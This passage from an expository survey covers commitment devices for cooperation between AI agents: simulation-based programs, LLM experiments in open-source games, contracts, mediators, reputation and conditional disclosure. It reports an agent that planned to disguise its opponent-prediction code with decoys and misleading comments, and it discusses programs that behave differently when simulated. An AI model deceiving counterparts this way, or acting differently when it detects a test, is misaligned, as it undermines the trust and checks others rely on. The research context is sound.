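Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a much simpler program, which uses a small probability e:

```
with probability e: cooperate
otherwise: run the other program against me and do what it does
```

If the program always ran its opponent, two copies would run each other forever. The small chance of cooperating outright prevents this. Suppose both companies submit the program. The buyer's copy either cooperates at once or runs the supplier's copy, which either cooperates at once or runs the buyer's copy again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability e, so the chance that it is still going after n runs is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The average number of runs is 1/e. With e = 0.05, that is 20 runs, and the chance of needing more than 100 is about 0.6%. The chain can end only when a copy cooperates outright,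 and every earlier run then copies that choice, so both companies cooperate.

Now suppose the supplier submits a program that always defects. The buyer's program cooperates with probability e, which gives the supplier 5. Otherwise it runs the supplier's program, sees it defect and defects too, which gives the supplier 1. On average the supplier gets

5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

It would get 3 by cooperating, so it gains from always defecting only if e is above 1/2. The table shows the trade-off in choosing e.

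| e | Average number of runs | Payoff from always defecting | Payoff from cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.20 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.00 | 3 |

The supplier could also defect only some of the time. If its program cooperates with probability q, the buyer's program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, and the supplier's average payoff works out at

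1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q².

This is highest at q = 1 if e is at most 1/3. At e = 0.4, a program that cooperates about 83% of the time gets slightly more than 3. So with these payoffs, two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium only if e is at most 1/3.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. His program plays a single game, with each simulation taking the place of an earlier round. He also shows how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for the one-shot versions. Cooper and colleagues point out that simulation-based programs are more robust than exact matching because they treat two programs alike if those programs act alike, even if their variable names differ.

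The calculation assumes that the supplier's program behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. A program that could detect a simulation might cooperate there and then defect in the real game. A party that lets others simulate it can also expose itself to new threats. And no repair helps if only one side adopts it. Tennenholtz's program defects against both FairBot and Oesterheld's program because their texts differ from its own, so FairBot always defects in return and Oesterheld's program almost always does.

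### Experiments with language models

For years, researchers studied program games mostly as theory, using a few programs they had written by hand. Language models can now write such programs and read those written by others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested both abilities in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

To test how well models can read programs, the researchers gave them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct after the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B got 56% on the original code when it answered immediately and 75% when it reasoned first. Models did worse on strategies that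 use randomness.

Whether 88% is good enough depends on the payoffs. In the sensor deal, suppose the buyer's agent judges the supplier's program correctly 88% of the time and cooperates whenever it judges the program cooperative. A supplier whose program cooperates then gets 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 on average, while one whose program defects gets 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. Cooperating gives the supplier a higher average payoff as long as the buyer's agent is right more than 5/7 (about 71%) of the time. This assumes that mistakes are random, but a supplier that wanted to cheat could try many programs on the same model and submit one that the model misreads. The test also measured only how a strategy treats an unconditional cooperator, and a program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator may still defect against one that sets conditions.

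To test program writing, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where that helped. Each pair completed 10 cycles of writing and playing, and the researchers repeated the experiment 10 times. Before writing a new program, an agent saw the opponent's previous one, and the new program could read the opponent's current code while running. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players on a grid gain a point for each coin they collect, but a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

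All three types of agent generally scored best against the cooperative agents. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. The researchers then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

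The programs examined each other's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the record of earlier moves. The agents still adapted to their opponents, but mostly when writing the next program. Each match lasted 10 rounds, so ordinary reciprocity could sustain cooperation even if neither program read the other. These results are therefore weak evidence that language models can reach a program equilibrium in a one-shot game.

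A separate trial came closer to testing programs whose texts don't match. Two DeepSeek-V3 agents each wrote a program without consulting the other, under instructions to cooperate if the opponent's code looked similar enough to their own. Over 10 matches of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of all moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed a round of mutual cooperation. But both programs came from the same model, and the prompt suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive, so the trial does not show how much of the cooperation came from comparing code.

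One agent in the Coin Game shows the kind of deception a reader might face. It planned to predict its opponent's next move while hiding that it was doing so. It intended to copy the opponent's helper functions to make its code look familiar, add a decoy function, and describe the program as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program left out the decoy and the misleading comments, and its prediction loop is easy to see. Comments and names do not change what a program does, so a careful reader can ignore misleading ones, though a hurried reader may not.

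Lin and colleagues used o4-mini to improve programs in turns. The model read one player's code, wrote a reply, and revised it using error messages and scores before the players switched roles. In three simple games with three actions per player, the programs quickly reached the best joint outcome. In a harder task, where two players on a grid had to collect food together, the results were unstable and the average score fell in later stages.

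These experiments did not test whether programs can deter cheating, because both players received the same payoff in the three simple games, and neither could collect any food without the other in the harder task. The finished programs also did not read each other. The model had read the opponent's code when it wrote them. In one of the simple games, a program contained the comment "I am committing to cooperation. Please match me." Its code returned the same action whatever the opponent did. That is enough when both sides want the same thing, but in the sensor deal the other side would exploit it, so the program itself has to check the other's code and respond to it.

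### When the behaviour is in the weights

FairBot and Tennenholtz's program are a few lines long, and anyone who reads them can work out what they do. A language-model agent's behaviour, however, depends mainly on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why one neural network can't simply read another's weights. First, a network that takes another's weights as input has to be very large, and the other network would then have to grow to read the larger one. Second, very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering the units within a layer changes the list of weights but not what the network does, and even a layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

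Exact matching can still work if both companies run the same published model with the same instructions and settings. Comparing the files then shows that they are running the same system, but not what that system will do. The buyer's and supplier's agents would also normally have different instructions, because they serve different principals.

The buyer could simulate the supplier's agent without interpreting its weights, by running a copy on the proposed deal and seeing what it does. But the buyer would need the model and the agent's private instructions, which might include the lowest price the supplier would accept. Repeated runs also give only statistical evidence. An agent that cooperated in all 100 runs might still defect about 3% of the time, and the buyer would learn little about situations it did not try.

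A more practical arrangement is for the agent to write a short program that makes the decision, as the agents did in these experiments. The other side can then read the program without having to understand the model that wrote it. This works only if the program controls the action and the model can't override it. The other side also needs proof that the program it read is the one that runs. If the program asks a language model what to do, the reader must again interpret the model's weights.

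A program controls only what its owner has connected to it, even if anyone can read its code. As with a smart contract, the buyer could read the supplier's code and still not know which sensors the staff put in the crate.

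## Committing through payments, mediators or repeated dealings

The buyer doesn't need to understand the supplier's agent if something outside the agent makes cheating unattractive or impossible. A contract can impose a financial penalty for cheating, a trusted third party can act for both sides, and expected future business can be worth more than the gain from cheating once. These methods require someone to observe or control what the agents do, but nobody has to read their code or weights.

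### Making the cheat pay

Suppose both companies sign a contract under which a company that defects must pay the other 2.5 points. If both defect, the two payments cancel. The contract changes the original payoffs to those in the table below, again with the buyer's payoff first.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Buyer defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

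If the supplier cooperates, the buyer gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If the supplier defects, the buyer gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, and the same is true for the supplier. Both also have reason to sign, since each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

Suppose a company that cheats a cooperator must pay it t. Like the supplier's deposit, t must be above 2 to deter cheating, since the cheat's payoff of 5 − t must be less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A company that cooperates with a cheat gets t, which is better than the 1 it would get by also cheating only if t is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other side does. If the payment is between 1 and 2, one company can end up cheating while the other cooperates. At 1.5, for example, a company gains by cheating a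 cooperator (3.5 against 3) but also by cooperating with a cheat (1.5 against 1).

This assumes that somebody always catches the cheat. If a court or a program catches it with probability p, the expected payment is pt, so t must exceed 2/p. A payment of 2.5 therefore deters cheating only if the chance of being caught is above 80%. The contract also gives a buyer a reason to report good sensors as bad, because it would collect 2.5. A third party therefore has to judge whether the sensors are good, which is a problem for whoever enforces the contract.

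In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell studied such contracts for agents trained by reinforcement learning, before most work on agents used language models. In their set-up, one agent proposes payments that depend on what the agents do, and the contract takes effect only if all the others accept. The agents can still choose any action, but the environment transfers the payments automatically, so no agent can refuse to pay.

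They prove that if all agents can see the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. In the proof, the proposer offers a contract that fines any departure from the best joint plan so heavily that nobody gains by departing, and charges a signing fee that leaves the others exactly as well off as they would be without a contract. In the sensor deal, the buyer gets 1 without a contract and 3 with one before the fee, so a supplier that makes the proposal can charge a fee of 2. The outcome is efficient, but the supplier keeps the whole gain, ending up with 5 while the buyer gets 1.

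In the experiments, groups of two, four or eight agents learned to play five games. In one game, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing by itself. A contract paid the cleaner a small sum for each piece of waste removed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation at every group size. In Cleanup with more agents, standard training did poorly, perhaps because the agents had to learn how to respond to contracts while also learning which ones to propose. Christoffersen and colleagues then trained agents on random contracts before teaching them to propose and accept contracts. In nearly all of the harder games, this did at least as well as training one controller to run every agent. But the researchers designed each type of contract by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

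### Why freely chosen payments can fail

The efficiency result depends on a single agent making all the proposals. Christoffersen and colleagues show that it can fail if a second agent also gets to propose, because an agent may use an early contract to improve its position before the other's proposal.

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) shows that promises of payment can lead to an inefficient outcome even when courts enforce them, contracts cost nothing and nobody has private information. In the paper's model, each player publicly promises to pay others certain amounts if certain actions occur, and then everyone plays the game. The outcome can be inefficient because each player designs its promises to steer the others to its own advantage. Many economists would expect an efficient outcome under these conditions, following Ronald Coase's 1960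 argument that parties who can bargain freely will deal with the harm they do each other.

The sensor deal shows how. Suppose each company promises to pay the other 2.5 if the other cooperates. These promises produce the same table as the contract above, so both companies would cooperate and get 3. But the buyer can do better by making two different promises:

- If the buyer itself cooperates, it will pay the supplier 10.
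- If the buyer cheats and the supplier ships good sensors, it will pay the supplier 1.1.

The first promise makes cooperating so expensive for the buyer that everyone knows it will cheat. The supplier then gets 1.1 by shipping good sensors and 1 by shipping bad ones, so it ships good ones. The buyer gets 5 − 1.1 = 3.9, which is more than 3, but the total falls from 6 to 5.

The buyer can get almost 4 this way whatever the supplier has promised, because it can hand back any money the supplier's promises would bring it, plus just over 1. The supplier can do the same. Since the deal is never worth more than 6 in total, the two companies cannot both get almost 4, so at least one always wants to change its promises. No pair of fixed promises is therefore stable, including the pair that leads to cooperation.

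A jointly signed contract avoids this because it lets a party charge the other side as well as pay it. A buyer that makes the only proposal gets 5 from an efficient contract with a signing fee, so it has no reason to use a trick worth 3.9. With one-sided promises, the buyer can only give money away and cannot collect the gain from full cooperation.

Jackson and Wilkie also find that side payments can lead to inefficient outcomes in games that had an efficient equilibrium without them. They expect institutions to respond by restricting which side contracts people may write, or by bringing in third parties to hold bonds and settle disputes. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players can, in one sense, sustain more efficiency by taking turns making offers than by making them simultaneously. A marketplace for agents would therefore have to decide who may propose a contract,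 whose consent it needs and how to enforce it.

### Letting a mediator act for both sides

Payment contracts leave the agents in control and change what they earn. A mediator takes over the choice itself, but only for parties that want it to. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) studied mediators of this kind. In the sensor deal, the mediator would publish this rule in advance:

```
if both companies delegate to me: cooperate for both
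if only one delegates: defect for that one
```

Each company now has three options.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects | Supplier delegates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Buyer delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the supplier acts for itself, delegating gives the buyer the same as defecting. If the supplier also delegates, the buyer gets 3 by delegating instead of 1 by defecting. Delegating also gives the buyer more than cooperating does, so the buyer loses nothing by delegating, whatever the supplier does. Both companies defecting is still an equilibrium, because a company that delegates alone still gets 1, but either company can switch to delegating without risking a loss.

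Without the defection clause, delegating would be an unconditional promise to cooperate, which the other company could exploit.

The mediator relies on the same kind of conditional promise as Tennenholtz's matching programs, but the companies only have to read one short program instead of each other's. It also needs no payments and no judgement afterwards about who cheated. But it must control the actions, and it has no more control than the matching programs over what goes into the crate.

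Both companies must also trust the mediator. If the mediator secretly defects for the supplier after both have delegated, the supplier gets 5 instead of 3, so the supplier would pay up to 2 for this. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that research on cooperation between AI agents too often assumes an honest mediator. An auctioneer who has seen every bid can add a fake one to raise the price the winner pays. On blockchains, the operators who decide the order of transactions can see other people's pending trades and insert their own just before or after them. A mediator that vouches for agents' secret parameters can take bribes to misreport them, because no single agent has the evidence to expose it. Participants may also give an honest mediator false information.

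Sun and colleagues recommend replacing trusted mediators with cryptography and decentralised systems. They work at Flashbots, Pantera Capital and the Ethereum Foundation, which all have a stake in blockchains. Many of their examples of mediators exploiting users come from blockchains, so decentralisation alone doesn't prevent this exploitation.

### Dealing again

Companies that expect to trade again may not need a contract or a mediator. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a company gives to the next deal relative to the current one. It combines the chance that there will be a next deal with any preference for earlier money. Suppose both companies follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. A company that keeps cooperating gets

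3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A company that cheats gets 5 from that deal and 1 from every later deal, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ is at least 1/2. If the companies care equally about all deals and each deal has an 80% chance of leading to another, cooperating is worth 15 and cheating is worth 9.

The more forgiving tit for tat needs a higher δ. A company facing it can cheat, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and cheat again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Cooperating every round is at least as good as this only if δ is at least 2/3. Under grim trigger, however, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. If the buyer wrongly judges 5% of good batches to be bad, cooperation will last about 20 deals on average.

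If both sides know which deal will be the last, no δ is high enough to sustain cooperation. Neither side has a reason to cooperate in the last deal, so neither can be punished there for cheating in the one before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, back to the first.

For repetition to work, the buyer must also detect cheating quickly. Suppose the companies trade every month, but cheap sensors take a year to fail. The supplier can cheat 12 times before the buyer notices, so the condition becomes δ¹² ≥ 1/2, which requires a δ of at least about 0.94. A quick test on delivery could bring the required δ back down to 1/2.

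The same threat can work through reputation between companies that may never meet twice, because future partners can punish a company for cheating others. Suppose each future partner hears about past cheating with probability q, and defects if it has heard. A company that always cheats then averages q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q in later deals, and honesty earns at least as much as cheating overall when qδ is at least 1/2. With δ at 0.8, at least 62.5% of future partners must hear about the cheating.

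Partners must also learn why a company defected. A company that defects against a known cheat is enforcing the rule, but it looks like a cheat itself if its record lists only its own actions. To tell the difference, partners must also see the history of the company it defected against, and perhaps the history of that company's earlier partners. Sun and colleagues note that software agents are more prone than people to Sybil attacks, in which one party operates under many identities. A cheat that can easily start again under a new name has little reputation to lose, so records should be attached to the principal rather than the agent.

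### Comparing the devices with language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all four devices on the same language models in *CoopEval*. They first prove that each device can support any outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. For devices that rely on future rounds, this holds when those rounds are likely enough. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under every device. Differences in the results therefore come from how the models behaved and how the researchers set up each device, not from what rational players could achieve.

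The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each to maximise its own points and matched it with every model, including itself. They repeated each combination three times, which came to more than 50,000 decisions. The models played four games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 2 each, mutual defection 1 each, and cheating a cooperator 3 against 0.
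- In the Public Goods game, three players each kept a point or put it into a pool. The pool grew by half and everyone got an equal share, so each point contributed returned only half a point to the contributor.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differed, the lower player got its number plus 2 and the higher player got that same lower number minus 2. Each player therefore wanted to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
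- In the Trust Game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

In the repetition setup, each round had a stated 80% chance of leading to another, and players saw the last three rounds. In the reputation setup, players changed partners every round. One version showed players their partner's recent games, and a fuller version also showed the histories of the partner's earlier opponents.

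The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves. Each agent proposed a contract that attached a payment to every action, or a mediator that chose an action based on how many players delegated to it. The agents then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A winning contract took effect only if every player signed it. If a mediator won, each player decided separately whether to delegate to it.

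Without any device, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the Public Goods game. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. These payoffs tend to rise with cooperation rates, but they aren't the same measure. The figures for single games are the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report, converted to this scale.

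| Device | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
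| Payment contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Contracts did best overall, but most of their lead over mediators came from the Public Goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts and mediators did almost equally well, and in the Trust Game, repetition did better than either.

The best device also depended on the model. Both versions of Gemini scored highest under contracts, at 1.06 with reasoning and 1.14 without. A score above 1 means a model collected more from the other players than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. GPT-5.2 (0.83) and Qwen (0.78) also did best under contracts. Claude scored 0.86 with mediators but only 0.56 with contracts, where it was sometimes too generous to models that defected. GPT-4o scored slightly higher under repetition (0.50) than under contracts (0.45), and only 0.24 with mediators. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when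 a good mediator was available.

Most models could design a workable contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did, and in the Public Goods game 94% did. Only one proposal had to win, so one competent designer was often enough for the whole group.

The poor results for reputation are harder to explain. More information made the results worse, and models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. The long nested records may have confused the models. If so, the problem is more with these models and this format than with reputation itself.

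Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common. Average payoffs rose to 0.99 with repetition and to about 1.00 with either mediators or contracts, but fell to 0.02 without any device. They could not run this test for reputation. Exploiting others was not a successful long-run strategy among the six models. Because the simulation only changed how common each model was, it did not test what would happen if developers trained new agents specifically to exploit a contract or mediator.

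The experiment is better evidence than most about agents from different developers, because models from four companies played against each other. But the researchers wrote all the prompts, supplied a common format for proposals and ran the vote. Their software enforced every contract and ran every mediator perfectly, so no agent could withhold a payment, dispute what had happened or bribe the mediator. Every player also knew all the payoffs, whereas private information makes real bargaining hard. Each combination was repeated three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. The results support the claim that language models can choose and use these devices once somebody has built them, but they provide little evidence about whether independent companies could build them.

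### Choosing a device

| Device | Whom the parties must trust | What someone must observe or control | Whether the parties must meet again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment contract | Whoever judges the outcome and moves the money | What each side did, soon enough to collect | No |
| Mediator | Whoever runs it | Who has delegated, and the actions themselves | No |
| Repetition | No third party | What the other side did in earlier deals | Yes, with no known last deal |
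| Reputation | Whoever keeps the records | What each side did to others, and why | No, but each needs future partners who will see its record |

A payment contract is usually the best choice for a single order between strangers if an outsider can test the goods. The payment can come from the principal's assets, so it does not matter which developer built the agent. A mediator suits decisions that happen entirely in software, such as bidding or releasing data, because it can carry out the action itself. Repetition is the cheapest option for companies that trade often and discover cheating quickly. It still works if one company switches to another developer's agent, as long as its trading partner holds it responsible for what the old agent did. Reputation can cover deals too small to justify a contract, but CoopEval's results suggest that agents would need a simpler summary of past conduct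 than a full record of who did what to whom.

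## Disclosing private information only to those who reciprocate

DiGiovanni and Clifton designed a device that shows a party's private information only to counterparts whose own devices commit them to disclose in return and to keep to an agreed outcome. It is meant for cases where proving a claim would also expose something else. Contracts, mediators and matching programs can make a promise binding, but they don't make it safe to offer that kind of proof.

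### Why a strong country hides its strength

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, a challenger offers a defender a share of a disputed territory, and the two go to war if the defender refuses. Only the defender knows whether its army is weak or strong. The example uses variables, but suppose the territory is worth 100 points, each side loses 10 points by going to war, and the defender wins with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. On average, war then gives a weak defender 20 points and the challenger 60, while it gives a strong defender 60 and the challenger 20.

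The challenger has two sensible offers. An offer of 60 is enough for either type of defender and leaves the challenger with 40. An offer of 20 is enough only for a weak one. If q is the probability that the army is strong, the low offer brings the challenger

80(1 − q) + 20q = 80 − 60q,

which is more than 40 whenever q is below 2/3. Let q be 0.2. The low offer is then worth 68, so the challenger makes it, and a strong defender refuses and fights. Any split that gave the strong defender between 60 and 80 would have been better for both.

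The defender could let inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Suppose the challenger gains 15 and the defender loses 20 if a surprise attack hits the weak site, while the challenger loses 25 if it attacks the other site. Without an inspection, the challenger would have to guess the site and would expect 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 25 = −5, so it doesn't launch a surprise attack. After an inspection, it would raise its offer to 60, the least a strong defender accepts, and then attack the weak site, leaving the defender with 60 − 20 = 40. The defender refuses the inspection because it gets 60 by refusing and fighting.

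Even without the weak point, the strong defender would gain nothing from proving its strength, because the challenger would offer just enough to avoid war and keep the rest. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games in which the informed party has a similar reason to keep the other side from learning what it knows. In some equilibria, the informed party ends up worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

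Now suppose the defender admits inspectors only if the challenger has already bound itself to offer the defender 30 if its army is weak and 70 if it is strong, and to attack neither site. A strong defender then gets 70 instead of 60, and the challenger gets 30 instead of the 20 it would get by fighting.

The promise not to attack has to last as long as the secret is useful. The model ends after the challenger decides once whether to attack, but a year later a real challenger would still know which site was weak.

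### A device with two rules

In the general version, each party learns its own type, chooses a device, and submits it at the same time as the others. A device has a disclosure rule, which determines separately for each other party whether to reveal the owner's type to them, and an action rule, which determines the owner's action. Both rules take the other parties' devices as input. The action rule also takes a shared random signal, in case the agreed outcome involves a lottery. A device can disclose the whole type or nothing, and it cannot misreport the type.

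To reach an agreed outcome, every party submits this device:

```
disclosure: show my type to each party that submitted the agreed device
action: if every party submitted the agreed device,
            play my part of the target outcome
        otherwise, play my part of the punishment
```

The target outcome specifies what everyone does for each combination of types. In the war example, the target outcome is that the defender accepts an offer of 30 or 70, depending on the army's strength, and no one attacks.

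Two parties that each say "I will disclose if you do" could wait for each other forever. These devices avoid this problem, as Tennenholtz's matching programs do, because each rule depends on which device the other party submitted, not on what that device does.

### Which outcomes the devices can support

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these devices. It concerns Bayesian Nash equilibria, in which each type of each party does as well as it can on average, given its beliefs about the others' types. The payoffs that parties can reach in such an equilibrium are exactly those that meet two conditions:

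- They are feasible, meaning that some plan, possibly with a shared lottery, produces them when everyone's type is known.
- They are interim individually rational. "Interim" refers to the moment when a party knows its own type but not the others'. The other parties must have a single punishment that would leave every type of a deviating party no better off than the target outcome does.

In symbols, the second condition for party j is

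xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max over aⱼ of E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ(t₋ⱼ))], for every type tⱼ.

The left side is what party j expects from the target outcome when its type is tⱼ. The right side is the most it could expect from any action aⱼ while the others carry out the punishment τ. The punishment can depend on the punishers' own types, t₋ⱼ, but not on tⱼ, which they may not know.

The terms in the war example meet both conditions. The defender can punish the challenger by refusing every offer, which leaves the challenger with 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, compared with 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 under the target outcome. The challenger can punish the defender by offering nothing and attacking a site at random, which lowers the defender's payoff by another 10 on average. A weak defender then gets 10 and a strong one gets 50, compared with 30 and 70 under the agreement.

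The proof that the agreed devices are in equilibrium is short.

1. If every party submits the agreed device, they all disclose to one another. Each then knows all the types and can play its part of the target outcome.
2. If one party submits anything else, the others still disclose to one another but not to that party. They know enough to carry out the punishment, while the deviator knows only its own type.
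3. By the second condition, no action now gives the deviator more on average than the target outcome would have. It therefore has no reason to submit a different device.

The theorem also rules out any other equilibrium payoffs. If an equilibrium gave some type less than the second condition requires, that type could decline to commit and play its best action against whatever the other devices then did.

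The second step works only if the deviator doesn't learn the defender's type. Suppose the defender disclosed its type before checking the challenger's device. A challenger that broke the agreement would still face a war worth 52 on average, but it could also gain a guaranteed 15 by attacking the weak site. It would get 67 in total, more than the 62 from the agreement, so the threat of war would no longer deter it. The contracts that Peters and Szentes studied can punish a party that doesn't disclose, but they support fewer outcomes because they reveal their owner's type unconditionally.

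### Why honesty needs no reward

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) had already characterised what parties with private information can achieve through conditional commitments alone. In its theorem, equilibrium payoffs must be feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible. Incentive compatibility is required because nobody can verify a party's type, so a weak defender could act as a strong one would and collect 70 instead of 30.

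That condition makes guaranteed peace impossible in the war example, even if the parties can fully enforce their promises. A plan that always avoided war would have to give both types of defender the same share on average, or the type with the smaller share would claim to be the other. A strong defender must get at least 50, because it can secure that much under punishment. The challenger would then keep at most 50, which is less than the 52 it can secure by fighting.

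Verified disclosure removes the third condition. A weak defender cannot show inspectors a strong army. It can either submit the agreed device, which reveals the truth, or submit another one and be punished. The outcome can therefore differ for weak and strong defenders, even if one would prefer the other's terms.

By the same reasoning, agents can avoid the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit on bargaining, which assumes that neither side can prove its claims. In the earlier example of sealed offers, the buyer who valued the goods at $60 and the seller whose cost was $40 would disclose these figures and trade at $50. Averaged over all the values and costs in that example, the gain from trade would be $16.67, compared with at most $14.06 without disclosure. Refusing to trade is enough to punish an agent that deviates, because that agent then gains nothing.

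The drawback is that disclosure must be verifiable. Inspectors can count tanks, and an auditor can certify what a sensor cost to make. The most a manufacturer would pay is harder to prove because it depends on the company's plans. Its agent might disclose its full instructions, including a price ceiling, but a company willing to pay $60 could have written $45 if it expected the disclosure. The agent's honesty would not prevent this, because the lie would come from its principal.

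### When simpler disclosure is enough

If the defender could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, the usual unraveling would prevent the war, and it would not need a conditional device. But being able to choose which facts to prove does not always prevent war. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives the example of a village whose warriors camp on a mountain. Tougher warriors camp higher up. Attacking paratroopers don't know where the camp is, so they land at their best guess. If the warriors are weak and camp low, that guess is farther from the village than the camp is, so the village would rather say nothing. In the model's equilibrium, about 62% of possible villages stay silent and fight, even though in some of these cases both sides would prefer a settlement.

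The same version of the paper includes an auction in which two firms bid for a good and both pay their bids, even the loser. Each firm's value for the good is private and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The firms' average combined gain depends on what they can commit to:

| What the firms can do | What happens | Average combined gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bid as usual | Both hide their values, and each bids half the square of its value | 1/3 |
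| Make binding promises | Both bid nothing and toss a coin for the good | 1/2 |
| Make binding promises and disclose conditionally | The firm with the higher value wins with a token bid | Just under 2/3 |

The firms agree not to compete, so their gain comes at the expense of whoever collects the bids. They also disagree about which arrangement is best. A firm with value s expects s/2 from the coin toss and about s² from conditional disclosure, so it prefers the coin toss if s is below 1/2.

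### A program that checks behaviour

The device in the theorem works only with exact copies of itself. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton extended Oesterheld's simulation program, which cooperates with a small probability e and otherwise copies what the other program does in a simulation. Their version has the unwieldy name εGroundedFairSIRBot, in which SIR stands for "strategic information revelation". It answers two separate questions, whether to disclose and how to act. In outline:

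```
asked whether to disclose:
    if this level's random number is below e: disclose
    otherwise: disclose to a program only if it would disclose to me
               and play its part

asked for an action:
    if any other program would not disclose to me: punish
    if this level's random number is below e: play my part of the target
    otherwise: play my part if all the others would play theirs,
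               and punish if not
```

The program checks disclosure first because it may need everyone's type to determine its part in the target action. In a group of three or more, playing its part can also mean punishing another member. The program discloses its type to its fellow punishers because they need one another's types.

The program finds out what another program would do by running it, and that program may run the first in turn, adding a level of simulation each time. Answering one question can require the other program's answers to both questions, so a two-party exchange can involve 1,024 simulations ten levels down. All programs at a given level share one random number, because they would almost never all stop together if each drew its own. Low numbers at two successive levels end the whole process. This has probability e² for any given pair of levels, so it is certain to happen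 eventually. All the copies at that depth then disclose and play the target, the copies one level up detect this and do the same, and so on back to the real decision. Copies of the program therefore reach the target outcome with certainty.

The programs can read the random numbers but not their own simulation depth, so they can't use depth to distinguish a simulation from the real game.

A party that submits a different program can sometimes exploit the random stop. The others are sure to punish it for departing from the agreement unless one of the first two random numbers is below e, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − e)². If u is the largest payoff anyone can get in the game, DiGiovanni and Clifton show that no deviation gains more on average than

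u((1 − e)⁻² − 1).

With u = 1, the bound is about 0.02 for e = 0.01 (1/0.9801 − 1) and about 0.23 for e = 0.1 (1/0.81 − 1). A smaller e leaves less to exploit but makes the simulations run deeper.

| e | Most a deviator can gain (u = 1) | Chance of disclosing unconditionally | Average levels before two low numbers in a row |
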